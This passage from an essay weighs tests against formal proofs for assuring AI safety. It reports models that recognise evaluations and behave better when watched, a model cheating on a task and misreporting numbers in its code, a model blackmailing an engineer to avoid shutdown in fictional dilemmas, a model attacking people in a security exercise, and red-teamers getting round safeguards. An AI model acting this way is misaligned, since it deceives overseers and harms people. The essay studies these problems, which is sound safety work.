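By this rule, 3,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. That is good enough for many products, but a model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail on a million of them. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and would still allow 1,000 failures a day.

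Three million runs are feasible if each one is a short answer. But if each run is an agent task that takes a day, a developer would need 100,000 copies of the agent working for a month. One failure in 3,000 runs also raises the limit to about 0.16%, and if the developer retrains the model to fix the problem, the new model has no record of clean runs.

This method doesn't work for the largest risks. Showing from a clean record alone that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below one in a million would take three million years without one. Stuart Russell, who also signed the joint paper, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer". He compares the risk from AI with the levels people accept from nuclear reactors and asteroid strikes.

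Engineers can still use tests to help establish very low failure probabilities. They measure how often each component fails, then use a diagram called a fault tree to calculate how the failures could combine. Dalrymple and colleagues list this method among the ways to get stronger bounds from observation. The method needs a theory of how the system works as well as tests, so it supports their claim that tests *alone* are insufficient.

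All these calculations assume that use resembles testing. Suppose one real request in 10,000 is hostile in a way that no tester thought of, and the model fails on every such request. Three million clean test runs would suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but the true rate would be at least 100 times higher. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that conditions will change after release, because powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations.

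Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how tests could improve. With a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalise, researchers could draw conclusions about a wider range of situations from a limited set of tests. They think this and other advances could make the bounds from careful evaluations "substantially stronger". So their complaint that tests give too little assurance is partly about the current state of the science, though other parts of it, such as the three million years, will not change.

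### When models recognise a test

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues warned that a deceptive model might detect features found only in test environments. By late 2026, researchers were measuring something similar in products that people use.

As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's investigators use interpretability tools to look inside a model during its alignment audit. An AI judge then scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The judge found good evidence of this in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

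In cheema's view, Anthropic discloses far too little about how this awareness affects the model's behaviour. That effect determines how informative a pass is. If a model recognises every test but would act the same way anyway, its results are as informative as those of a model that never notices. Anthropic asks Claude for this consistency in its constitution, the document that describes how the model should act.

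In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect of telling a model that it is being tested, using one task with a tempting way to cheat. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with a sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. Anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the sentence would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold.

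The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It measures only the effect of adding the sentence, so even 34% could be too low if Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without that sentence.

Fable 5.2's overall results were so good that peralice at first suspected the graders of wrongly marking honest runs as cheating. A closer look showed that the graders were right, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code in ways that changed what the solution did.

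The AISI incident is similarly hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The newer models' results are reassuring if training explains them, but they are weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere if the explanation is awareness of the test. The complaint that tests give too little assurance looks strong when two expert organisations cannot settle this for the same incident.

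Test awareness is a much weaker reason to dismiss bad results than good ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

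Monitoring after release could make up for some of the weakness of tests, but it is also getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

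One reason is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. His team at Anthropic wants to respond by monitoring the model's internal activity directly.

But Lindsey also says his team has shifted from mainly trying to fully understand how neural networks work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. This shift is bad for proof, because Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn networks into ordinary code needs something close to that full understanding.

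### How training can spoil a test

Developers can make a test less informative by training on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with older Claude models and fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This only reduced its misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

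Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test greatly improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common. In the example of the 1,000 models, if the training taught all 100 dangerous models to pass without making any of them safe, a model that passed would still have a 10% chance of being dangerous.

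They then tried training that looked nothing like the test. The new examples showed a person asking for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI giving a thoughtful answer. These worked as well as the test-like examples while using one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

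These results are the best evidence here for the empirical approach. Kutasov and colleagues found training methods whose benefits carry over to unfamiliar situations, and used tests to distinguish them from methods that only improve a score. Their results also suggest keeping some tests completely separate from training.

But Anthropic's researchers agree with the advocates of proof that these tests do not guarantee Claude is safe. Claude Opus 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on these dilemmas, which the researchers describe as a result on their current tests, "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". They add that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action. They also do not fully understand why some of their methods work, so they cannot predict how well the methods will carry over to new settings.

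### Measuring how hard a system is to break

Developers also use tests to find out how much effort it takes to defeat their safeguards. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that AISI's red-teamers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models, about a 40-fold increase. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

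Safeguards that take AISI's attackers hours to break rather than minutes provide real assurance, but only against attackers about as good as AISI's. A more capable AI might break the same safeguards in minutes.

Automation has greatly weakened the objection in Davidad's thesis that red-teaming is "not very scalable" because it takes so much human effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building a red-teaming method at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find ways past its safeguards. The method is automated, and Anthropic compared it with bounties for getting past its filters against biological weapons.

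His other objection, that red-teamers cannot try everything, still holds. When an automated system beats human attackers, we learn that it finds more flaws than they do, but not how many remain. Comparing two separate searches can give a rough estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system finds 40 flaws and people find 30, including 24 of the system's 40, or 60%. If people also found 60% of all flaws, there are about 50 in total, and the two searches together missed about four. But this estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and the flaws that both searches miss are likely to be the hard ones, which a capable adversary would look for.

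### The argument from recoverable failures

Critics who have answered the advocates directly, such as Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, mostly argue that proofs will not work in the physical world. They do not try to show that tests can give enough assurance for very capable AI. Researchers who were not replying to the advocates make a better positive case for empirical methods.

Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that alignment has turned out to be easier than people feared, since developers can survive many failed attempts. If they are right, developers don't need three million clean runs before releasing a model, because they can release a series of models,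 each somewhat more capable than the last, and learn from what goes wrong.

The AISI incident fits this description. Mythos 5's actions affected real people, two organisations investigated and published what they found, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

The answer depends on whether people can recover from the failures. Suppose each of the next 20 generations of AI has a 10% chance of a serious failure. If one serious failure in 100 is unrecoverable, the total risk of an unrecoverable failure is about 2%. If one in five is unrecoverable, the total risk is about 33%. Garriga-Alonso expects failures to remain recoverable because progress is smooth and new models are expensive, so no single model will give anyone a decisive advantage. This is a forecast about economics and technology, and tests of today's models cannot confirm it.

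Leike is more cautious about the future, saying developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that basic methods of overseeing AI have worked better than he expected, but that much of this will break down once models are far beyond human ability.

These researchers agree with much of the advocates' warning about very capable systems. They disagree more about what to do next. Leike wants to keep improving empirical methods, which already exist, while the advocates want to prepare a different kind of assurance for the point where those methods may fail.

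### Whether proofs have the same weakness

Proofs about the physical world also rely on observation, since somebody has to check that the world model is accurate. In Davidad's thesis, models audited by human experts are the "root of trust" for the whole certification. This could undermine the advocates' case, because if people cannot learn enough from observation to trust an AI, they may not be able to learn enough to trust a world model either.

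Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe whenever its world model is correct, and people are 99% confident in the model. The proof then supports 99% confidence that the system is safe. The system may be safer than that, because a mistake in the model does not always lead to harm. If a backup would prevent harm in nine out of ten cases where the model is wrong, people can be 99.9% confident. But the extra 0.9 points depend on the backup, so people need evidence that it works.

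An advocate who believed that observation can never justify enough confidence would therefore have to give up on proof too, except for purely mathematical systems. To avoid this, advocates need to show that people can test a world model more reliably than they can test an AI.

Advocates can reasonably reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit and leaves people with less to test. The tank's proof needs only three facts about the gauge and the pressure. If people are 99.9% confident in each fact, they can be at least 99.7% confident that all three are true, even if the errors are related. The proof covers every situation in which those facts hold, so people do not have to test the controller in each one.

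A pass is almost worthless for a deceptive AI because the AI can recognise a test and behave better than usual. This problem does not exist for pressure gauges, valves and most of the other equipment that advocates of proof do test. This difference is the strongest argument for proof as an improvement on testing, and the 2026 evidence about test recognition strengthens it.

But with 500 facts instead of three, 99.9% confidence in each guarantees only 50% confidence that all of them are true, and with 1,000 facts it guarantees nothing. A long list of assumptions is therefore useful only if people know each one extremely well. People also can't test an assumption that nobody thought to write down, such as that the tank's valve is free of sludge.

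The reply also fails when the world model has to include other AI systems. Suppose the proof for a power grid depends on how AI agents that trade electricity will react to a shortage. Engineers could test those agents, but the agents might recognise the test. If the engineers instead assume that the agents could do anything, they might be unable to prove that any way of running the grid is safe. Proofs will face this difficulty more often as advanced AI becomes a larger part of the world.

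### Who is consistent

Someone who thinks tests give no guarantee, or too little assurance, can still use them until proofs are ready, as the joint paper proposes. Even someone who would never accept a 5.3% risk has good reason to prefer it to a 10% risk. But someone who thinks tests give no assurance at all would have no reason to use them.

If Tegmark and Omohundro meant their 2023 sentence literally, it conflicts with their later position. They most likely exaggerated. Omohundro has since accepted that test results can bound a system's error rate when nobody is attacking it, which would be impossible if tests provided no evidence.

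Davidad's 2024 thesis is consistent on this point, because he expected people to audit the world models and never claimed that observation was useless. His later confidence in models' values would not meet the standard he set then, but he has openly changed his mind.

The concessions weaken one part of the advocates' case, the contrast they often draw between proof, which gives certainty, and testing, which does not. The contrast holds for mathematical statements. For a system in the physical world, both methods leave some doubt, so advocates have to show that proof leaves less. They can do this convincingly for a chip or a tank, but they have not yet done it for an AI that deals with people and other AI systems all day.

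Bengio has the most difficult position of the four. The red-teamers who help check his guarantee would be testing a neural network rather than a gauge, and a dangerous predictor might behave well during the tests. He argues that his training method gives predictors no incentive to do this. If he is right, the red-teamers' results will be trustworthy, but they cannot tell from those results alone whether he is right.
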